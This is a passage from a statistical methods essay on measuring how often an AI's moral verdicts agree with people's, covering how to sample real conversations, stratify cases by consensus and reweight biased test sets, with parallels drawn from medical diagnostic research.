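But that is an assumption about who asks for advice, and people can be unsure about cases that almost everyone else finds clear. Someone in a controlling relationship may sincerely wonder whether it is normal for a partner to read all their messages. Undisputed cases can also have high stakes. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked about infant care, medication doses and credit card debt, and some said they had turned to AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional.

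What counts as a wrong verdict is also less obvious when a case is contested. An AI that takes the minority side disagrees with 55% of people on a case that splits 55–45, but may disagree with 95% on a clear case.

Agreement data can't settle this argument, because the argument is about which cases matter. But the evaluator can state the weights. If 10% of questions are contested, giving them half the total weight counts each contested question nine times as heavily as a clear one. Readers who find that excessive can recompute the score with different weights if the evaluator publishes the agreement rate for each stratum.

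In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering every section of the company's Model Spec that concerns text-only conversations. The models complied with the document in 72% to 89% of cases. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking these absolute scores too seriously, because they aren't weighted by how important each situation is or how often it arises. They recommend comparing models section by section instead.

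### Moral situations that nobody presents as a dilemma

Evaluators who search for dilemmas will miss situations that nobody has described as dilemmas. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) explains how writers of short moral scenarios "pre-highlight" the moral issue. They keep the details whose moral importance is obvious, use loaded verbs such as "steal" and "lie", leave out distractions such as the weather, and usually end with a forced choice. Readers then assume that every remaining detail matters.

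Moral questions in real conversations are often harder to spot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes chats, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which people asked an AI about their spending, dating or career and sought its approval along the way with questions such as "is this okay". A search for posts that set out a conflict and ask for a verdict would probably miss these chats. It would also miss a user who asks for help wording a reference letter and mentions that the employee was fired for theft.

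An AI can fail on such a request because it doesn't notice the moral issue, even if it would give the usual verdict once someone pointed the issue out. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests for this with 1,000 computer-generated cases. The researchers add irrelevant information to a case and check whether the model's account of what matters morally changes in meaning. Their results are more optimistic than those of most earlier work. However, a model that overlooks the same fact in both versions would also look stable, and generated cases can't show how often real users bury a moral issue in a request for something else.

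To include these situations, the evaluator can draw conversations at random, without searching for moral words, and ask people to mark the ones that raise a moral question. The same method works for an agent if the evaluator picks random moments from the record of its actions. This method takes a lot of labor because most of what people read will have no moral content.

### How often moral questions come up in chatbot use

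The best published figures on real use come from Anthropic, which drew a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, leaving about 639,000. An automated classifier classified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, as requests for personal guidance, in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. It sorted these requests into nine domains, and the four largest were health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%).

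Ethics was one of the five smaller domains, so it made up at most 11% of guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all conversations. These figures may understate how common moral questions are, because the classifier gave each conversation only its most prominent topic. A man who asks whether to tell his wife about a gambling debt might count under relationships or finance. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most dilemmas on r/AmItheAsshole combine several topics. The classifier also left out questions asked in general terms, such as whether eating meat is wrong.

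Surveys seem to show much heavier use. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. This is compatible with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of conversations rather than people. Someone who has ten conversations a day and asks for advice three times a week does so in about 4% of them. Filtering for unique users gives a heavy user no more influence than an occasional one, which suits a claim about users but not one about conversations.

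The definition of the category also matters. An earlier Anthropic study searched 4.5 million conversations for "affective" ones, which included counselling, companionship, romantic roleplay and advice about other people. An evaluator who drew moral questions from that category would collect many conversations that contain none and miss people who ask about a dilemma at work in a businesslike way.

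Outside researchers can rarely draw their own sample from a company's records. When Anthropic shared data with three research groups, it redacted or removed groups of conversations that accounted for 3% to 4% of the total. Removing even this small share could take out a large part of the cases an evaluator wants if only about 6% of conversations ask for guidance and the sensitive ones are concentrated among them.

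### Public conversations and diaries

WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed twice to have them published. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it probably the best public dataset of its kind but warns that it doesn't represent all ChatGPT users, because unusually heavy users dominate it. Users who knew that strangers might read their chats may also have held back their most serious worries, although some shared sensitive information anyway.

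Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, used WildChat to find ethical questions on which a religious perspective might help. They started with 837,989 conversations from a release that excluded toxic ones. A search for question marks and question words produced about 1.2 million candidates. One language model cut these to about 4,500 and another to about 1,100, from which the researchers picked 205 by hand. They then added 138 questions from religious materials and partner organisations.

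These counts don't measure how common moral questions are, because the researchers wanted a narrow kind of question and told the first model to be strict. The sample also depends heavily on that model's accuracy. If it wrongly rejected just one candidate in a thousand, it lost about 1,200 suitable questions, more than a quarter as many as it kept. An evaluator can check for this by having people read a random sample of the rejected candidates.

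The manual stage also removed duplicates and questions with very similar wording. This makes a test set more varied, but if 40 users ask whether they may lie to a friend and one asks about reporting a colleague, the two questions get equal weight. Keeping a count of the duplicates would preserve the original proportions.

Diaries can capture events that people never mention to a chatbot. For *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann and colleagues (2014) sent 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five phone prompts a day for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. At each prompt, participants reported whether they had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Of 13,240 responses, 28.9% described such an act. About half of these events concerned care or harm, 14% fairness and 13% honesty.

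Random prompts make the diary close to a random sample of waking hours, which no collection of posts can offer. It is less suited to finding contested cases. Participants could label an act moral, immoral or "none of the above", but could not record that they were undecided. They were also more than twice as likely to hear about immoral acts as moral ones, so including hearsay would add wrongdoing they had no part in. An evaluator who ran a new diary could add an "unsure" option and ask only about situations in which the participant had to decide what to do.

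### Measuring closeness before seeing the AI's answers

Once the evaluator has a pool of cases, people should judge how close a call each one is before anyone sees the AI's verdicts. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call a case difficult because the AI got it "wrong".

Wingate and colleagues used model answers directly to select their final questions. They asked 1,125 Americans how strongly they would expect a religious reference in an answer to each of the 343 questions, compared these ratings with the models' answers, and kept the 150 questions with the largest mismatch. On those 150, the models mentioned religion less than people expected in every category. The selection partly guarantees this result, so the gap on all 343 questions would be a better guide to the models' general behaviour.

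Votes are the most direct measure of closeness, but evaluators can also ask people how difficult they find a case. Sheppard, Coenen and Moshirnia (2026), in *Judicial Perceptions of Legal Difficulty*, studied such ratings among laypeople and judges. In both groups, the ratings closely tracked how the votes on a case divided. Participants found a case easier when a larger share of the votes matched their own, whether they were in the majority or the minority.

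When one person finds a case difficult, the case may be close, or the person may be about to take a side that almost everyone else rejects. Suppose 90 of 100 people condemn an act and rate the case 2 out of 7 for difficulty on average, while the 10 who accept it give an average rating of 5. The overall average is 2.3, which correctly suggests a clear case, but an evaluator who relied on one of the 10 would call it hard. Evaluators who pick "difficult" cases by their own impression run this risk with every case. Difficulty ratings are more useful when several people give them and the evaluator also records each person's verdict.

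Small panels misclassify many cases even when everyone answers carefully. If a case splits people 60 to 40, three annotators will all agree 28% of the time (see the first section). With ten annotators, the evaluator could call a case clear if at least nine agree. This rule would call only 5% of 60–40 cases clear, compared with 91% of cases with 95% consensus. Requiring all ten to agree would reduce the share of 60–40 cases called clear to less than 1%, but would also reduce the share of cases with 95% consensus called clear to 60%.

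Misclassifying cases does not bias the overall agreement rate if the evaluator draws cases at random within each stratum and weights the strata correctly. It does make the rates for the separate strata harder to interpret, because the "clear" stratum contains some contested cases and the "contested" stratum contains some clear ones. A large sorting panel is therefore most valuable to an evaluator who wants to report on contested cases separately.

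### Dividing 500 cases among three strata

In stratified sampling, the evaluator draws a separate random sample from each stratum. The evaluator may take a larger fraction of one stratum than another, as long as every case in the target population has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

Suppose a random pool of 6,000 moral questions contains 4,800 clear cases, 900 intermediate ones and 300 contested ones. The evaluator can test the AI on only 500 questions, and expects it to agree with people on 97% of the clear cases, 85% of the intermediate ones and 60% of the contested ones. These figures are invented. In practice, the evaluator could estimate the agreement rates from a small pilot or from an older model's results.

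If the purpose is to estimate the overall agreement rate, the most precise division makes the number of cases from each stratum proportional to

$$W_k \sqrt{a_k(1-a_k)},$$

where $W_k$ is the stratum's share of the target population and $a_k$ is the expected agreement rate. The square root is largest when agreement is 50% and zero when the AI always agrees, because one case is then enough to learn the rate. The results here are 0.136 for clear cases, 0.054 for intermediate ones and 0.024 for contested ones, which divides the 500 into 318, 125 and 57.

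To learn how the AI handles disputed questions, the evaluator might take all 300 contested cases and 100 from each of the other strata.

| Stratum | Cases in the pool | Expected agreement | Sample for the overall rate | Sample for contested cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4,800 (80%) | 97% | 318 | 100 |
| Intermediate | 900 (15%) | 85% | 125 | 100 |
| Contested | 300 (5%) | 60% | 57 | 300 |
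| 95% margin, overall rate | | | ±1.9 points | ±2.9 points |
| 95% margin, contested cases | | | ±12.7 points | ±5.5 points |

The second sample more than halves the margin for contested cases and widens the margin for the overall rate by only one point. An evaluator who wants both figures might reasonably prefer it. For the overall rate alone, the calculation hardly matters, because matching the pool's proportions, with 400, 75 and 25 cases, gives a margin of 2.0 points instead of 1.9. If the guesses about agreement are wrong, the margins will differ from those in the table, but the estimate will still be unbiased.

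The evaluator must record the selection probabilities. In the second sample, each clear case stands for 48 cases in the pool and each contested one stands only for itself. Someone who ignored these weights and simply counted matches across all 500 cases would get an expected agreement rate of 72.4%, when the rate for the pool is about 93.4%. A carefully drawn sample can therefore mislead people as badly as an accidental one if they reuse it without the weights.

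Sorting the pool may cost more than testing the AI. Having ten annotators judge each of the 6,000 cases would require 60,000 judgments, and a smaller pool wouldn't contain 300 contested cases. A cheaper method is to collect three verdicts on every case, use them to sort the pool roughly, draw the sample, and then ask a larger panel about the 500 selected cases. Some contested cases will be in the wrong stratum, but each still has a known chance of selection. The evaluator can use the larger panel's votes to report agreement by consensus level, weighting each case by the inverse of its selection probability.

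The evaluator also needs to record every exclusion, including those made before the pool existed, with the rule, the number of cases removed and whether a person or a model applied the rule. Suppose a filter for private information removes 600 of 6,600 questions. The sample then represents only the 6,000 that remain, and weighting can't recover the others because they had no chance of being selected. If most of the 600 were about affairs, abuse or debt, they probably differ from the rest. A few authorised people could judge a random sample of the excluded questions to show how much they differ, even if the evaluator can never publish them.

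## Correcting an agreement rate from an existing test set

An evaluator who inherits a finished test set can't change its selection rule, but can often estimate the agreement rate in the target population. This requires the agreement rate in each stratum and the mix of cases in the target population. The test set also needs cases from every stratum, and those cases have to resemble those in the target population.

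### Reweighting step by step

Suppose a test set contains 500 cases: 100 clear, 150 intermediate and 250 contested. An AI agrees with the majority label on 97% of the clear cases, 85% of the intermediate ones and 60% of the contested ones, so its raw agreement rate is 74.9%. These numbers are invented, but the steps are the same for any test set:

1. Sort the cases into strata by consensus level, preferably using votes from people who didn't supply the labels.
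2. Calculate the agreement rate in each stratum.
3. Estimate each stratum's share of the target population, for example by having people sort a random sample of real cases.
4. Multiply each agreement rate by its stratum's share and add the results.
5. Calculate the uncertainty.

If the target population is 70% clear, 20% intermediate and 10% contested, the corrected rate is

$$0.70 \times 97\% + 0.20 \times 85\% + 0.10 \times 60\% = 90.9\% .$$

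Its standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{W_k^2\, a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}} ,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of test cases in the stratum, and $W_k$ and $a_k$ are again its target share and agreement rate. Here it is 1.4 points, so the 95% margin is about 2.7 points either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clear cases, because there are only 100 of them and they carry 70% of the weight. One more mismatch on a clear case would lower the corrected rate by 0.7 points, while one more on a contested case would lower it by 0.04.

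This calculation treats the shares as known. If the evaluator estimated them by sorting a random sample of real cases, the standard error would rise to about 1.6 points with 200 cases, or about 2.1 with only 50. This step can take fairly little work, because the AI doesn't have to judge the extra cases and they need no labels beyond the sorting votes.

Collecting more cases under the same selection rule wouldn't correct the raw rate. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulated an evaluator who samples human ratings of chatbot replies but includes too many rejected replies. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. In our example, 50,000 cases in the same proportions would still give a raw rate of 74.9%, with a misleadingly small margin of error of 0.4 points.

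### Two sources of weights

Survey statisticians have two standard ways to justify this calculation. The first is inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson (1952) introduced in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* for samples whose members had unequal chances of selection. Let $m_i$ again be 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch on case $i$, and let $\pi_i$ be the case's chance of entering the test set. The estimated number of matches in the whole population is

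$$\hat{M} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\pi_i} .$$

Suppose the evaluator drew the 500 cases at random from each group in a pool of 7,000 clear, 2,000 intermediate and 1,000 contested cases. Each clear case had a 1 in 70 chance of selection, so it represents 70 cases in the pool. Each intermediate case represents about 13, and each contested case represents 4. With these weights, the estimated numbers of matches in the pool are 6,790, 1,700 and 600, for a total of 9,090 out of 10,000, or 90.9%.

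The second method, post-stratification, doesn't require selection probabilities. As Little (1993) explains in *Post-Stratification*, the analyst sorts the sample into strata after collecting it and compares each stratum's size, $n_k$, with its known share of the population, $W_k$. Each case in stratum $k$ gets the weight $nW_k/n_k$, where $n$ is the size of the whole sample. Each clear case therefore counts as 3.5 cases (500 × 0.70/100), each intermediate case as 0.67 and each contested case as 0.2. The weighted agreement rate is again 90.9%.

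The two methods give the same number here but require different information. Inverse-probability weighting is reliable when the evaluator controlled how the cases were sampled and recorded their selection probabilities. Few builders of moral test sets did this, so evaluators usually have to use post-stratification, which assumes that the test cases in each stratum are similar to those in the same stratum of the target population.

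More detailed strata make that assumption more plausible, but soon leave too few cases in each. Three consensus levels, two majority verdicts and nine topics would produce 54 strata, with about nine cases each. The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, describes a common solution called multilevel regression and post-stratification. A model estimates the rate in each stratum partly from similar strata, and the analyst weights these estimates by the population shares. This makes the results more stable, but only if the strata are as similar as the model assumes.

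### How much the target shares matter

The same results for the same AI can produce very different corrected rates:

| Clear / intermediate / contested shares | Agreement rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 8% / 2% | 95.3% | 1.6 points |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 93.4% | 1.4 points |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 90.9% | 1.4 points |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 86.0% | 1.4 points |
| 20% / 30% / 50% (the test set) | 74.9% | 1.8 points |

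Moving 10% of the population from the clear stratum to the contested one lowers the rate by 3.7 points, which is more than twice the standard error in any row. An evaluator who is unsure of the shares should therefore publish the rate for several plausible mixes. A single rate with a narrow margin of error would hide the larger uncertainty about the target population.

Rankings of models are sometimes reliable even when the shares are uncertain. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much a test set's mix of cases can distort the measured gap between two models. Let $D$ be the average distance cases would have to move along the paper's 0-to-1 difficulty scale to match the target mix. If the gap between the models changes by at most $L$ per unit of the scale, the measured gap is wrong by at most $L \times D$.

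For MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, $D$ is 0.164 if the target is an even spread of difficulty. If the gap between two models changes by no more than 5 points over any tenth of the scale, $L$ is 0.5 and the error is at most 8.2 points. A model with a measured lead of 10 points would then still be ahead after the correction, but one with a lead of 5 might not. The evaluator still has to justify the value of $L$, which is difficult if the test set has no cases on part of the scale.

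### Differences within a stratum

Reweighting can't correct an agreement rate that is wrong within a stratum because the test cases there are unusual.

Pan and Pan (2026) tested this kind of correction in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, where they could compare the result with the true value. They studied whether language models' answers respond properly to changes in a calculation. They gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to the model GLM-5.3, along with versions in which they had changed one intermediate value. The model gave the right new answer for 50.7% of all the problems, but for 58.1% of those it had solved in their original form. Keeping only the solved problems would therefore overstate its performance by 7.4 percentage points.

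Pan and Pan then reweighted the solved problems by the number of operations, a rough measure of difficulty. This removed only 23% to 34% of the error. Even among problems with the same number of operations, the model did better on the changed version if it had solved the original. These differences, which reweighting by the number of operations couldn't remove, accounted for 4.2 of the 7.4 points.

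Grouping cases by consensus level could be just as inadequate in a moral test set. Suppose the 100 clear cases are short and tidy, while clear cases in real conversations come with distracting details. If the AI agrees with people on only 87% of the real ones, the true overall rate is 83.9%, and the corrected rate of 90.9% is 7 points too high. The evaluator could add strata for length or topic, but not for differences that nobody recorded. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* points out that the labelled data alone can't show whether a correction for selection is right. The best check is to draw a few dozen clear cases at random from the target population and see whether the AI agrees with people on them as often as on the test set's clear cases.

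### Strata built from noisy votes

Sorting errors cause a similar problem. Suppose 90% of cases in the target population have 95% consensus and the other 10% have 55% consensus, while a test set contains equal numbers of both. Three annotators judge each case. The evaluator uses their majority verdict as the label and calls a case clear if they are unanimous. An AI that always gives the verdict most people hold would match the label on 95.1% of cases in the target population but only 78.4% of those in the test set.

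Reweighting by the share of unanimous cases in the target population gives 85.7%, which removes less than half of the error because the unanimous cases in the test set include many contested ones on which three people happened to agree. These are much rarer among unanimous cases in the target population. If ten other people sorted the cases, with nine or more in agreement counting as clear, the corrected rate would be 91.5%, which is still 3.6 points too low.

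The evaluator also has to use the same sorting procedure on the test set and on the sample that supplies the target shares. A panel of ten is unanimous less often than a panel of three, so using different panel sizes would make the two sets of cases look different even if they were identical.

### Cases chosen for a model's errors

If the builders kept only cases that the tested model got wrong, its score is 0% in every stratum, so reweighting the strata can't correct it. Inverse-probability weighting can't either, because the cases the model got right had no chance of being selected.

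The correction does work if the builders also kept a random sample of the matches. Suppose that, for the earlier model that matched people on 900 of 1,000 cases, they kept all 100 misses and a random 90 of the matches. The raw agreement rate is 90/190, or 47%. Each kept match represents ten cases and each miss represents one, so the corrected rate is 900/1,000, or 90%. Builders who want a difficult test set can therefore make a correction possible by keeping a small random sample of the cases they would otherwise discard.

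### Bounds for a missing stratum

Suppose the original 500-case test set had no clear cases. The evaluator would still know that the AI agrees with people on 85% of intermediate cases and 60% of contested ones. With target shares of 70% clear, 20% intermediate and 10% contested cases, the last two strata contribute 17 and 6 percentage points to the overall rate. The clear cases could contribute from 0 to 70 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 23% to 93%.

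Economists call this partial identification, because the data rule out some values without determining a single one. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, stresses that inference always requires assumptions about the population and how it was sampled, in addition to data. Fischman's analysis of appeals courts used the same kind of reasoning to rule out some combinations of hard cases and clear errors.

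The evaluator can narrow the range by adding assumptions and saying what each one contributes:

| Assumption about clear cases | Possible overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23% to 93% |
| Agreement is at least as high as on intermediate cases (85%) | 82.5% to 93% |
| Agreement is at least 95% | 89.5% to 93% |

The second row may not hold, because agreement can fall as consensus rises, as with the relationship advice in *Recognition Without Authorization*. The bounds also have sampling error. The 82.5% depends heavily on the agreement rate for 150 intermediate cases, and its standard error is about 2.6 points.

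The evaluator can replace the assumption with a little new data. If the AI matched people on all of 60 randomly chosen clear cases, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the AI's agreement rate on clear cases is at least 95%. The overall rate would then be between about 89.6% and 93%, ignoring sampling error in the other two strata.

Sun and colleagues propose filling gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty by having a language model rewrite existing questions to the missing level. Of the 25 benchmarks they examined, eight had no questions in an interval covering at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. In a trial on eight benchmarks, adding three questions to each reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by about a third on average. Rewritten moral cases could show whether an AI fails on clear cases at all. But they wouldn't be a random sample of the missing cases, so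 the evaluator would still have to assume that the AI treats them like real ones.

### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call the problem described in the first section spectrum bias. It occurs when a study of a test includes too narrow a range of patients.

Leaving borderline cases out of a test set can make a test look more accurate, as Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) showed in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They compared several coronavirus antibody tests with a laboratory measure of how well each blood sample blocked the virus. When they removed 241 samples with borderline results from their set of 856, the share of positive samples that one test detected rose by nearly 10 percentage points, while the best test's share rose by only about 2. The researchers had weighted the results to represent all 4,185 people in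 the original survey, but the weights couldn't make up for the missing borderline samples.

Correcting for the wrong characteristic doesn't solve the problem either. In Usher-Smith and colleagues' hypothetical infection test, a doctor knows that 10% of his patients with cold-like symptoms have a bacterial infection. Using accuracy figures from a study of clear cases, he calculates that a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection. With figures from the general population, he would get 50%. He adjusted for how common the disease was but not for how many patients were near the cutoff. An evaluator would make the same mistake by reweighting a moral test set to match the share of acts that people condemn while ignoring how contested the cases are.

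### When the AI's verdict decides which cases people check

Verification bias arises when the test result influences who receives the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

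Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten patients with normal scans, so the five missed cancers represent about 50. After correction, the scan's detection rate is 57%.

An evaluator faces the same problem when people mainly review posts that an AI moderator condemned. If the AI's verdict replaces the scan and human review replaces the biopsy, the raw agreement rate is 85 out of 115, or 74%. Weighting each reviewed case by the inverse of its chance of review raises the rate to 83%.

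The usual corrections assume that, among cases with the same test result, the decision to check a case doesn't depend on whether the result was right. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, found that several such methods performed well in simulations where this assumption held. They also reanalysed a study of a light-based breast cancer test in which only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy. Correction lowered the estimated share of cancers the test detected from 79% to 29%, and one 95% interval ran from 18% to 55%. A moral test set would violate the assumption if people reviewed only the verdicts that users appealed, and users appealed mainly the wrong ones.

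Large weights also make a correction unstable. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer instead of five would raise the corrected detection rate from 57% to 87%. If our 500-case test set had only ten clear cases and the AI matched people on all of them, the corrected rate would be 93%. A single mismatch would reduce it to 86%. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for ten matches out of ten, although the true rate for clear cases could plausibly be as low as 69%. An evaluator with so few clear cases needs either more of them or an interval designed for small samples.

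### Range restriction in correlations

Psychologists have a related problem when they study whether an entrance test predicts later success, because they know outcomes only for the people admitted. The admitted group has a narrower range of test scores, which lowers the correlation between scores and outcomes. In a simulation for *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) found a correlation of 0.57 among 1,000 applicants but 0.37 among the 20% who were admitted.

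The standard correction, due to Robert Thorndike, is

$$R = \frac{u r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}} ,$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the restricted group, $R$ is the estimated correlation in the full group, and $u$ is the full group's standard deviation on the test divided by the restricted group's. It assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every score. It also assumes selection on that test alone. When admission also depended on school grades, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the formula gave a correlation about 0.10 too low on average, while a version for indirect selection was nearly right.

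The formula applies to correlations between human and AI ratings, not to agreement rates. When Schröder and colleagues reworded familiar scenarios, the correlations fell from at least 0.97 to 0.64 or less, and people's ratings moved closer to neutral. If the standard deviation shrank in the same proportion as the average distance from neutral, we can use the formula in reverse, with $u$ = 1.1/2.9. Range restriction alone would then lower a correlation of 0.97 to about 0.83, so the narrower range explains part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

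Psychologists have also overcorrected. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that researchers often took a large correction from studies of job applicants and applied it to studies of current employees, where the range of scores was usually not much restricted. The revised estimate for how well cognitive tests predict job performance is 0.31, down from 0.51, although newer data also contributed to changes of this kind. Sackett and colleagues recommend correcting only when there is a sound basis for estimating the restriction.

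Evaluators should not take the target shares of contested and uncontested cases from an unrelated test set. But leaving the raw rate uncorrected isn't always safer. If half the cases in a test set are contested, and nobody believes the same is true of the target population, a range of corrected rates is more informative than the raw rate alone.

### A reporting template

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing the usual average, a score weighted by actual use, and a measure of how much performance varies between tasks. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that medical reporting guidelines recommend that researchers describe how severe their patients' disease was. An evaluator of moral agreement could combine these ideas in a short table. The entries below use the 500-case example and assume that a privacy filter removed 5% of the target population before anyone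 estimated the shares.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | Moral questions that users asked one chatbot during a year |
| Selection rule | Researchers chose 500 of 4,000 candidate cases and favoured disputed ones; no model's answers influenced the choice |
| Strata | 100 clear, 150 intermediate and 250 contested cases, sorted by ten people who did not supply the labels |
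| Agreement in each stratum | 97%, 85% and 60% |
| Target shares and their source | 70%, 20% and 10%, from a random sample of 200 questions sorted in the same way |
| Weight per case | 3.5, 0.67 and 0.2 |
| Raw agreement rate | 74.9%, with a 95% margin of 3.6 points |
| Corrected agreement rate | 90.9%, with a 95% margin of 3.1 points, including uncertainty about the shares |
| Rates under other shares | 93.4% for 80/15/5 and 86.0% for 50/30/20 |
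| Bounds including the filtered questions | 86.4% if the AI disagrees with people on all of them, 91.4% if it agrees on all of them, before sampling error |
| Main untested assumption | The AI agrees with people equally often on test cases and real cases in the same stratum |
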